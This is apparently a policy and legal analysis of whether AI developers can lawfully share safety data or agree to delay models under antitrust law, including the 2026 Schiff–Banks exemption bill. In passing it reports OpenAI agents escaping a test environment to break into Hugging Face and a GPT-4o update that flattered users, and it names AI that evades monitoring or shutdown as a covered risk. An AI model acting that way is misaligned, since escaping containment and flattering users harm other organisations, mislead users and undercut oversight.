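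Nuclear insurance suggests that experts can sometimes judge a new risk with little loss data. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which later proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had put the figure at one in 20,000. Trout and colleagues credit much of the insurers' accuracy to their engineers and inspections. AI developers may likewise learn more from detailed investigations than from many brief reports.

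The case for pooling information about causes and fixes is much stronger than the case for pooling forecasts. Developers could test this by classifying the causes of incidents in one generation of models and checking how many recur in the next. If most do, old reports will still help prevent new failures, even when the old failure rates no longer apply.

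## Can AI developers lawfully pool safety data under existing antitrust law?

AI developers can probably pool technical reports of past incidents and share test methods without breaking American antitrust law. Sharing results from unreleased models is riskier, and exchanging planned release dates could easily be illegal. No American court has ruled on a pool of AI safety data, so these are predictions based on cases about other industries.

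### How courts judge exchanges of information

Two early cases about data sharing among wood producers had opposite outcomes. In the first, *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), 365 hardwood producers with about a third of the country's output reported their production, stocks and every sale to their trade association, including the price and the buyer's name. The association circulated the details to all members, and its manager of statistics urged them not to overproduce. The members had not formally agreed on prices, but the Supreme Court held that the scheme was an illegal conspiracy to restrict output and raise prices.

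In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), 22 companies made about 70 percent of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. Their association gave them average costs, along with prices and volumes from completed sales. The figures were public and did not identify individual companies. The Court found nothing illegal. The flooring companies had a larger market share than the hardwood producers, so the different outcome depended mostly on what information each group shared and how they used it.

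In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 companies that made about 90 percent of the cardboard boxes in the Southeast told each other, on request, what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. The exchanges were irregular, and each company remained free to set its own prices. Although prices were falling and new companies were entering the market, the Supreme Court ruled the exchange illegal because there were few large sellers, the boxes were nearly identical and buyers chose mainly on price. In such a market, a seller who knows a competitor's price has much less reason to undercut it by more than a little.

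*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) was a criminal case about plasterboard makers who phoned competitors to check the prices they were offering. The Court said that exchanging prices is not illegal in itself, because it can make a market more efficient. It told judges to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and said that exchanging current prices poses the greatest risk to competition. It also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent.

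A federal appeals court applied these ideas to pay in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). Fourteen oil companies allegedly exchanged salary data for managers, professionals and technical staff, with a consultant combining some of the figures. The data included current salaries and future pay plans. The companies met to discuss the data, which employees could not see. The court let the case proceed without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

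Several facts matter in these cases:

- Concentration: An exchange is more dangerous when a few companies control most of the market.
- Age: Past figures are safer than current ones, and plans for the future are the most dangerous.
- Detail: An average is safer than a figure that identifies one company or customer.
- Subject: Prices, wages and output attract more suspicion than technical matters.
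- Audience: Data that customers can also see are less useful for coordination than data that only competitors get.

Market concentration counts against the leading AI developers, since three companies supply the models behind most deployments. Secrecy may also count against them, because a pool cannot safely publish the details of a working attack. The legal case for an AI safety pool therefore depends heavily on what kind of information it shares.

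Safety benefits alone may not persuade a court, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* also argues. But shared incident reports would also benefit competition if they help each developer sell a more reliable product. Developers would have a much weaker argument if they claimed that competition itself makes AI dangerous.

### The safety zones that no longer exist

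Until 2023, competitors could use a federal safety zone as a guide for surveys of prices, wages and costs. It came from joint policy statements by the Justice Department and the FTC on health care in the 1990s, but lawyers in other industries relied on it too. It had four conditions:

- An independent third party managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five companies contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25 percent of it.
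- Nobody could use the results to identify a particular company's data.

Example – An AI pool under the old conditions

Suppose six developers report a total of 400 incidents to an independent body, and one of them reports 120 of those. That developer accounts for 30 percent of the total, so the statistic falls outside the zone. If the body leaves that developer out, the other five have 280 incidents, and the statistic can fall inside the zone only if none of them reported more than 70.

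The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A Justice Department official had argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms could make old data more useful to competitors. The withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal, but companies lost the assurance that the agencies would not normally challenge them.

In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the agencies considered them outdated. FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

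The guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of each affected market. It did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, such as price fixing. A few small AI developers might have qualified, but the leading ones would almost certainly have been too large. When the guidelines were withdrawn, the leading developers therefore lost little actual protection, though they did lose an explanation of how the agencies would analyze a plan.

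In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked them to restore the 20 percent zone and add a 25 percent zone for research and development. It also proposed a two-year grace period for collaborations that outgrow the limit, so that members would not lose protection because their research succeeded. Even the higher limit would exclude a pool of the largest AI developers. They would benefit more from ICLE's separate proposal to protect the sharing of certain kinds of data, such as cyber threat information.

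The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other organizations had asked them to address AI, but Just Security reported in August that the agencies had issued nothing on AI security. In November, several of the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance, and one asked the agencies to respond promptly.

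Ferguson is less friendly to AI companies than his 2024 dissent might suggest. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. This is consistent with his dissent, since guidelines tell companies how the agencies will apply the law, while an exemption changes the law.

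### What enforcers want from data companies

Recent cases against companies that collect competitors' data give some idea of what the agencies would want from an AI pool. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that landlords gave the company confidential data and received recommendations based partly on their competitors' data.

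According to ICLE, the confidential data at issue included rents in signed leases, discounts, renewal terms and occupancy forecasts. Asking rents posted on public websites were not at issue.

In November 2025, the Department announced a proposed settlement. Its main terms were:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own data and public data, but not competitors' confidential data.
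- RealPage may train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must stop surveying landlords for competitively sensitive information and stop discussing trends based on confidential data at meetings about the software.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

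The 12-month limit is four times the three-month age in the old safety zone. If an AI pool had to wait a year before sharing test results, many of the results would describe models that nobody used anymore. But the settlement concerns rents, and the agencies have not asked for a similar delay for technical safety data.

Agri Stats collects data from meat processors. The Justice Department sued it in 2023, alleging that it gave processors frequent, detailed reports on each other's prices, costs and output but refused to sell the same reports to the restaurants and grocery stores that bought the meat. Processors could allegedly work out which competitor was behind some of the figures. The department said Agri Stats' customers accounted for more than 90 percent of chicken and turkey sales and more than 80 percent of pork sales. In 2024, a federal court refused to dismiss the case, but it did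 not decide whether the allegations were true.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotels used the same pricing software, which combined each hotel's own data with rates that competitors had published on travel websites. It did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claims. Competitors can therefore use a common supplier, as long as it does not pass confidential data between them.

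### Applying the law to four kinds of information

Reports of past incidents probably carry the least antitrust risk of anything developers could share. Suppose a developer tells its competitors that an agent escaped its test environment through a flaw in common software, and explains how to fix the flaw. The report does not help anyone set a price or plan a release. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the plaintiff would struggle to explain how the report harmed competition.

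The report could carry more antitrust risk if it included how many customers used the product, what they paid or when the developer planned to bring it back. The pool could omit those facts without making the warning less useful. It might still need to name the developer so that others could ask technical questions. Naming the source is less risky here than in the box makers' exchange because competitors would learn about a failure instead of a price.

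A shared test method also carries fairly low antitrust risk if any developer can use it and each remains free to choose another. It resembles a technical standard, which courts generally judge under the rule of reason. But members could design the test to make a competitor's product look unsafe. One expert in the Chamber's collection warned of a "long history" of companies using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

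Example – The electrical code

A maker of plastic electrical conduit asked a fire safety association to approve the product for use in buildings. Steel producers feared the competition and recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the leading steel conduit producer was not immune from antitrust liability.

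Results on an unreleased model are much harder to share lawfully because they can reveal what a competitor is about to sell and roughly when. The information is recent, identifies one company and concerns a market with few competitors. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason if the purpose was to find dangers, but a plaintiff could argue more plausibly that the sharing harmed competition. For example, a developer that learns its competitor is six months behind might spend less on improving its own model.

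Developers could reduce that risk by sending the results to an independent evaluator that shares only a warning and a fix. They could also limit the results to safety staff who have no role in product decisions. Neither step would help much if everyone could identify the model from the warning.

Planned release dates are the riskiest of the four kinds of information to share, because they directly concern future competition and developers rarely need each other's dates to fix a safety problem. If two developers agree to release no earlier than June 1, a court could treat the agreement as a restriction of output and condemn it under the per se rule. If they only tell each other their dates and both then choose June 1, the exchange is not automatically an agreement, but a court could use it as evidence of one, even if the developers called it a safety report.

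### The legal routes already open

Developers do not have to start a pool and wait to see whether anyone sues. They have four main ways to reduce the risk:

| Route | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts apply the rule of reason. If the members notify the agencies, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses | Does not cover restrictions on output, or exchanges of price and sales data that the research does not need |
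| Justice Department business review letter | The Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan | Often takes months. Does not stop private or state lawsuits |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC or its staff gives a view on a proposed plan | Same limits. The FTC can withdraw it |
| 2014 cybersecurity policy statement | Both agencies say that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise concerns | Covers only cyber threats and does not bind courts |

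#### The research act

The research act defines a joint venture broadly. Felstead notes that the definition covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so a joint program of safety tests could probably qualify. To avoid treble damages, the members must notify both agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes their names and the venture's general purpose. A member that defeats a frivolous lawsuit may also recover its legal costs.

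Just Security argues that this route will generally be unavailable because AI safety work moves too quickly for formal contracts. The objection is fair when two researchers want to discuss a new flaw by phone, but it is weaker for a permanent data pool, whose members need a contract anyway and could notify the agencies once to cover later exchanges of the same kind. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information under a written agreement.

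The act would not protect a coordinated delay. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow output restrictions that reduce a specific risk, with time limits and review.

#### Letters, opinions and the cyber statement

A business review letter would also be better suited to a permanent pool than to an urgent warning. Developers may be able to wait several months before opening a pool, but not before telling competitors about an attack in progress. They could ask the Department to review the pool's contract, list of data fields and access rules. They could then share individual reports under those rules.

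The Justice Department has let comparable plans proceed. In 2000, it said it would not challenge a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to exchange information about cyber threats, including attacks as they happened. In a 2020 letter described by ICLE, it found that Avanci's plan to license many companies' 5G patents as a package was unlikely to harm competition, partly because patent owners could still license their patents separately. For the same reason, an AI pool would be more likely to win approval if its members could still share data outside it and ignore its recommendations.

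An FTC advisory opinion works in much the same way. If the Commission issues the opinion and later changes its mind, it will not act against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped the conduct promptly when told to. An FTC staff opinion gives less protection.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued their 2014 cybersecurity statement because lawyers had been warning companies against sharing information about threats. The agencies wrote that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their main reason was that this information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. The same reasoning applies to most AI incident reports.

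The statement probably covers information about some AI incidents, such as how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because those details would help other companies defend their systems. The statement would not cover reports that a model flatters its users or gives dangerous advice about a virus. In 2015, Congress added an antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, but that does not clearly cover other AI risks either.

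Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room to coordinate on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. None of these routes gives complete immunity, though, because customers could still sue.

### Does legal doubt prevent useful sharing?

Some legal experts believe developers share too little because they fear antitrust lawsuits. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for not cooperating more with other developers. A researcher who needs a lengthy legal review before contacting a competitor may not bother. Small developers can afford fewer such reviews, and most cannot join the Frontier Model Forum's exchange.

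The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. He testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. He said antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

But developers do share some information without an exemption. Forum members exchange jailbreaks and vulnerabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information to detect distillation, though ICLE notes that the companies were unsure how much the law allowed.

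These accounts are compatible because detecting distillation mostly requires information, such as suspicious account details and patterns of questions, while countering it might require several developers to refuse service to the same customer, which could be a group boycott. Meserole's testimony is therefore better evidence that antitrust law discourages joint action than that it prevents developers from pooling incident reports.

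Legal fears are also hard to separate from commercial ones. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only public models in 2025 because testing unreleased ones would have attracted antitrust scrutiny. They might equally have wanted to keep their next products secret. The Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Its writers belong to the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill to protect cooperation, so they have a stake in the argument that the law is the main obstacle.

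A developer could provide better evidence of whether antitrust risk deters data pooling by asking the Justice Department to review a detailed plan for sharing incident reports. If the Department approved the plan and competitors still refused to join, they would probably have reasons other than antitrust risk.

### The September 2026 class action

The lawsuit over the proposed slowdown, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, shows that public statements about safety can lead to an antitrust claim. Four subscribers filed it in a federal court in California on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for treble damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

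Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not on internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of September 12 as the proposal and other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a government waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue from this sequence that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead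 anyway.

Huamani reported that the plaintiffs object to a private agreement but accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs also point to the July statement in which employees of several developers acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The companies can argue that their executives were only expressing opinions. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors alone is not enough. The plaintiffs can also point to the executives' public responses to each other, but an executive can agree with an essay without promising to delay a product. The remark about several weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the work involved.

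No ruling has been reported, so the claims remain allegations. The case concerns the pace of development, not whether developers may pool incident reports. Even so, if members of a pool also discussed a slowdown, plaintiffs could easily connect the two.

### Information exchange under European Union law

Developers that operate in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans anticompetitive agreements between companies and anticompetitive "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

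Some exchanges are illegal "by object", meaning an authority does not have to prove they had harmful effects. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough, and that authorities may presume a company uses what it learns from its competitors unless the company proves otherwise. In 2024, the Court held that Portuguese banks' alleged exchange of future loan terms and recent lending volumes could be illegal by object even without a wider cartel. Developers that exchanged planned release dates would face a serious risk under these rulings.

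An incident pool is more like the credit register in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), which Spanish lenders used to share records of borrowers' debts. The Court said such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify each other from the data, and all lenders can use the register on equal terms.

AI developers would have trouble meeting the first condition and perhaps the second. An authority would then have to examine the pool's actual effects more closely. If it found a restriction of competition, the developers could still defend the pool under Article 101(3) by showing that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary, and that enough competition remains.

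The EU also exempts certain research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The largest developers together would probably exceed that limit. They could ask the Commission for informal guidance if their plan raised new legal questions. Otherwise they would have to judge for themselves whether it was legal, as European insurers have done since the insurers' exemption expired.

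## What would a statutory exemption for AI developers change?

An antitrust exemption would make little difference to developers who share technical reports of past incidents, because they can probably do so already. It would matter much more to developers who want to agree to delay their models. The main proposal in Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect both activities. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in the Senate as S. 5105 on July 23. Nine House members from both parties sponsored the companion bill, H.R. 9914, which went to the Judiciary Committee.

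### Which AI risks the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's text covers six kinds of risk. Each is the potential for an AI system to:

- be stolen, distilled or used by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an organization they control, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
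- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a likely and significant effect on security or public health
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, control it or shut it down
- improve AI on its own in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of those outcomes or benefits one of the four countries.

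The definition covers near misses because it depends on what an AI system could do. California's reporting law is narrower because three of its four categories require actual harm.

The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users probably would not, and neither would ordinary false answers or the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If developers pooled all their incidents, the exemption would protect only some of the records.

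### Sharing information

The bill's information clause would let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without notifying the government. They would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a developer could lend engineers to a competitor to help fix a dangerous flaw. Because the permitted purposes include testing and evaluation, developers could also share results from unreleased models, which is riskier under current law.

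A company that receives information keeps its protection only if it uses the information for a covered purpose and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, it might keep a competitor's test results away from the staff who set prices and release dates. The bill does not define "reasonable" or require anyone to inspect the controls before sharing begins.

The information clause does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. This list leaves out release dates. Suppose a developer warns its competitors that a model due on June 1 can plan cyberattacks. The competitors would have to rely on the purpose test and their internal controls to keep the date from affecting their own release plans.

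### Agreeing to delay

The delay clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The plan would not need the Department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length. Developers could send the notice and stop a training run the same day. Even the weak "negative option" systems in the title insurance case let a state reject a price before it took effect, whereas the Department would have to go to court to stop a plan.

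The Department would also have to withhold the notice from the public and could use it only in connection with an injunction. Some secrecy is justified, because a notice might describe a dangerous capability or an unreleased model. But the bill does not require even a public summary, so customers might wait months for a product without knowing that its maker had agreed with competitors to hold it back. By contrast, when a joint research venture gives notice under the existing research act, the government publishes the venture's general purpose and the names of its members.

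The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove that they qualified for the exemption. Even if they did qualify, the court could stop the arrangement if the Attorney General showed that it was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, a delay might increase those risks by letting a less careful competitor catch up. Higher prices alone would not be enough reason to stop an arrangement that qualified.

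### The exclusive purpose test

Under the bill, a company with an "exclusive purpose" can still have other purposes, as long as they account for no more than "an insubstantial part" of what it does. The bill does not specify how much is insubstantial.

The test also looks at why companies acted, not at the effect on their customers.

Example – A delay that costs customers money

Suppose the customers of three developers spend a total of $100 million a month on current models, and new models would give them the same service for 20 percent less. A two-month delay costs the customers $40 million. If a court finds the delay illegal, the customers can collect three times that, or $120 million. If the developers prove that they delayed only to fix a dangerous flaw, the customers collect nothing.

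The companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption allows. This protects customers, since the companies have most of the evidence about their own motives. But a developer might have to hand over years of internal messages and send its executives to testify before a court accepted its defense, so a cautious lawyer could still advise against joining a pool.

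### Price fixing, market allocation and boycotts

The bill's express ban on price fixing, market allocation and boycotts applies only to the information clause. The one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists the same conduct under "What Stays Illegal" without mentioning this limit. Under the delay clause, companies would have to show that their agreement limited AI in one of the ways listed in the bill and that safety was its only purpose.

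An agreement on prices would probably fail. Suppose two developers agree to charge at least $1,000 a month for a model that finds software flaws, arguing that a high price limits its use. They could limit dangerous use by checking customers' identities instead, and the extra revenue would suggest a commercial purpose.

Dividing up customers would be about as hard to justify. If one developer agreed to sell a model only to hospitals and the other only to banks, each would limit its deployment, but this would probably be no safer than both developers screening all their customers.

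Boycotts are a greater concern because the delay clause refers to limits on AI in general, not only on the agreeing companies' own models. It also covers companies that do not develop AI.

Example – A boycott in the name of safety

Suppose three developers and two cloud companies agree not to rent computing power to a new developer that refuses to run their safety tests. The agreement limits AI training, so it could fall within the delay clause. The developers may sincerely believe that the newcomer is dangerous, but they would also get rid of a competitor. A court would have to decide whether the commercial motive was more than insubstantial.

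The McCarran-Ferguson Act never exempts a boycott by insurers, whatever its purpose. If the delay clause had the same rule, the excluded developer would not need to prove its competitors' motives.

Congress might have reason to allow some joint refusals. If several developers want to cut off accounts they suspect of distillation, the information clause would not protect them, because it excludes boycotts. The delay clause might, since they would be limiting the use of their models. Congress could permit that response and still ban refusals to deal with competitors for any other reason.

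### The cybersecurity act behind the bill

The sponsors based the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to a press release from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The 2015 act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government. For example, a bank can tell its competitors which internet address an attack came from. The antitrust clause also covers helping to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat.

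The 2015 act does not protect agreements to delay products, so it is a precedent for only half of the AI bill. It also excludes more conduct from protection than the bill does, including exchanges of customer lists and of information about "future competitive planning". Schiff and Banks left both exclusions out of their bill. Adding the second would make it much harder for developers to claim protection for exchanging release dates.

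The 2015 act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add an amendment on government pressure over online speech. The latest extension runs until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the act through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

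The AI bill takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 act. If that act lapsed, courts might have to decide whether the definition still applied. Congress could avoid the problem by copying the definition into the new bill.

The uncertainty over the 2015 act also offers some evidence of how much companies need an exemption. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share cyber threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. This suggests that an exemption matters more to newcomers than to companies with an established exchange. But the evidence is weak because the short extensions kept the legal protection in place for most of the period.

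Daniel also thought the 2015 act's definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share. He favored updating them to include distillation. If Congress did that, it could protect some AI information without creating a separate exemption.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

Schiff and Banks first tried to attach their proposal to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. They filed it as an amendment on July 13, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later.

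The amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, but a court might still have ruled the resulting agreement illegal. The separate bill, introduced ten days later, also covers the agreement itself.

Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). No such exemption had become law by early December 2026.

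### How the bill compares with the insurance exemption

| | Insurance exemption | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The business of insurance, including joint work on prices. Much narrower for health insurance since 2021 | Sharing information about six kinds of serious AI risk, and agreements to delay or limit AI to reduce them |
| Regulator | State insurance departments | None. The Justice Department receives notice of delays but not of information sharing |
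| Licensing | States license advisory organizations | None |
| Examination | States can examine advisory organizations | None |
| Boycotts | Never exempt | Excluded from the information clause but not from the delay clause |
| Remedies | Ordinary antitrust remedies if the exemption does not apply, plus state regulators' own powers | Ordinary antitrust remedies if the exemption does not apply. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction if an exempt arrangement is likely to increase AI risks |
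| Expiry | None | None |

The exemption in the AI bill would be harder to qualify for than the one insurers have, because AI developers would have to prove every time someone sued them that they had shared data in good faith. Insurers only have to prove that their conduct meets the three statutory conditions.

Developers sharing safety data under the AI bill would face less supervision than insurers do. State regulators can question an advisory organization's figures and inspect its records, but no agency would be responsible for checking whether an AI developers' pool leaked product plans or kept small developers out. The bill's sponsors mention government bodies and the Frontier Model Forum as possible places for companies to coordinate, but the bill does not require developers to use any of them.

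Neither exemption has an expiry date, although the 2015 cybersecurity act had one. An expiry date would force Congress to review whether developers had shared more data and whether anyone had abused the law. But it can also allow an unrelated dispute to hold up the renewal of a useful law, as has happened with Paul's amendment.

### The 2026 debate over a waiver

Dario Amodei's case for a waiver depends partly on urgency. In September, he warned that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months, according to Godoy. If he is right, developers may not have time for a Justice Department review that takes several months. They may also need to discuss joint action before they know whether a court would allow it. Amodei asked for a waiver for certain safety conversations, which is narrower than an exemption for everything the companies might agree on.

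Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for a statutory exemption. His position is strongest for technical work, where developers can often help each other without discussing prices or release plans. A developer that waited for Congress might leave a known flaw unfixed for years. But the subscribers' lawsuit a few days later showed that going ahead without an exemption carries legal risk.

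Officials were hostile. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to AI companies asking for both regulation and an exemption, which he said would create "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The concern is reasonable, because large developers can afford to comply with complicated rules that small ones cannot, and an exemption would then let the remaining companies coordinate.

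Two Republican senators rejected the idea of an antitrust exemption on the same day, according to a Politico report reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. Ted Cruz said that if the companies were about to destroy the world, they should simply stop.

The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described it as a request for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the safety conversations in Amodei's essay. The two sides may therefore disagree partly because they have different proposals in mind.

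*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The case for this approach is that rules on who attends and what they discuss can address the legal risk without giving companies new rights. ISO already uses similar rules in its meetings with insurers.

### Do these arguments support an exemption for data?

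The best argument for exempting data is that fear of a lawsuit can stop useful sharing even when a court would allow it. Felstead made this point in a March 2026 Lawfare article that suggested a safe harbor for safety work or an exemption modeled on the cybersecurity act. A company that warns its competitors may have to defend itself in court, an antitrust risk it can avoid by staying silent. If the warning would mostly benefit the public, a cautious company may decide not to give it.

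The sponsors' main example is distillation. According to their summary, Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, which may not look suspicious on its own. Developers could find such campaigns sooner if they compared payment details and patterns of questions with one another.

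OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information to detect distillation, so their sharing does not show that developers need an exemption. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to prevent distillation, because it steals valuable products. They have less to gain by reporting their own embarrassing failures, and an exemption would not change that.

Google endorsed the bill, and its government affairs executive John Connell said it would help companies work together on standards and benchmarks. The press release does not list Anthropic or OpenAI as endorsers. The list is therefore weak evidence of what the leading developers would share, though the omission does not mean that either company opposes the bill.

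The officials' objections are less convincing against sharing data alone. Ferguson's concern about barriers to entry fits a plan that combines regulation with coordinated restraint. A pool of incident reports that any developer could join might help small companies most, since they see too few failures to learn much on their own. His concern could still apply to a closed pool, and the bill does not require developers to admit anyone.

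The experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection answered a question about coordinated rollout, but some of their reasoning also applies to data sharing. One said that Congress should not clutter the law with special exceptions, but accepted that legal risk might discourage useful cooperation. Another preferred agency guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. That flexibility would be useful for AI, since a statutory list of dangerous capabilities could soon be out of date. But agencies have already withdrawn guidance that companies relied on, and guidance does not prevent private lawsuits.

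There is a modest case for exempting the exchange of technical safety data. Developers can probably share most of it already, and the Justice Department could remove some of the remaining doubt by reviewing a detailed plan. An exemption would be most useful for urgent warnings and results from unreleased models. Excluding future competitive planning, as the 2015 act does, would make it safer.

### Do they support an exemption for delay?

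Developers need an exemption more if they want to agree on a delay, because the agreement itself could be illegal. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause work also make it look like a cartel. Developers have to commit to stopping, check that the others have stopped, and penalize anyone who breaks the agreement. A plaintiff could use each of these as evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

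Developers could instead sign separate contracts with a common auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

The *Professional Engineers* case shows why safety might fail as a defense. An engineering association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

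Cruz's answer is that the companies should just stop. Each company may do so on its own, which avoids the antitrust problem but does not address the race between them. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause certain training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. A developer that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others.

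This is a serious argument for allowing some coordinated delays, but it does not justify letting companies decide on them privately. Coordinated delay is close to what antitrust law is most meant to prevent, and the companies would often gain from it, since they could save money on training and sell their current models for longer. Even Felstead, who wants the law to allow more cooperation, opposes a general exemption and says that any narrow one needs conditions to keep it from covering ordinary collusion.

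The most important conditions in the Schiff–Banks bill depend on motives that an outsider would struggle to prove or disprove. The Justice Department would receive notice of a delay only just before it began, and the public would learn nothing from the notice. The department's antitrust lawyers might not be able to judge whether a model was dangerous enough to justify the delay.

In the title insurance case, regulators could reject prices but rarely examined them. Under the AI bill, the government would have even less control over an agreement to withhold a product.

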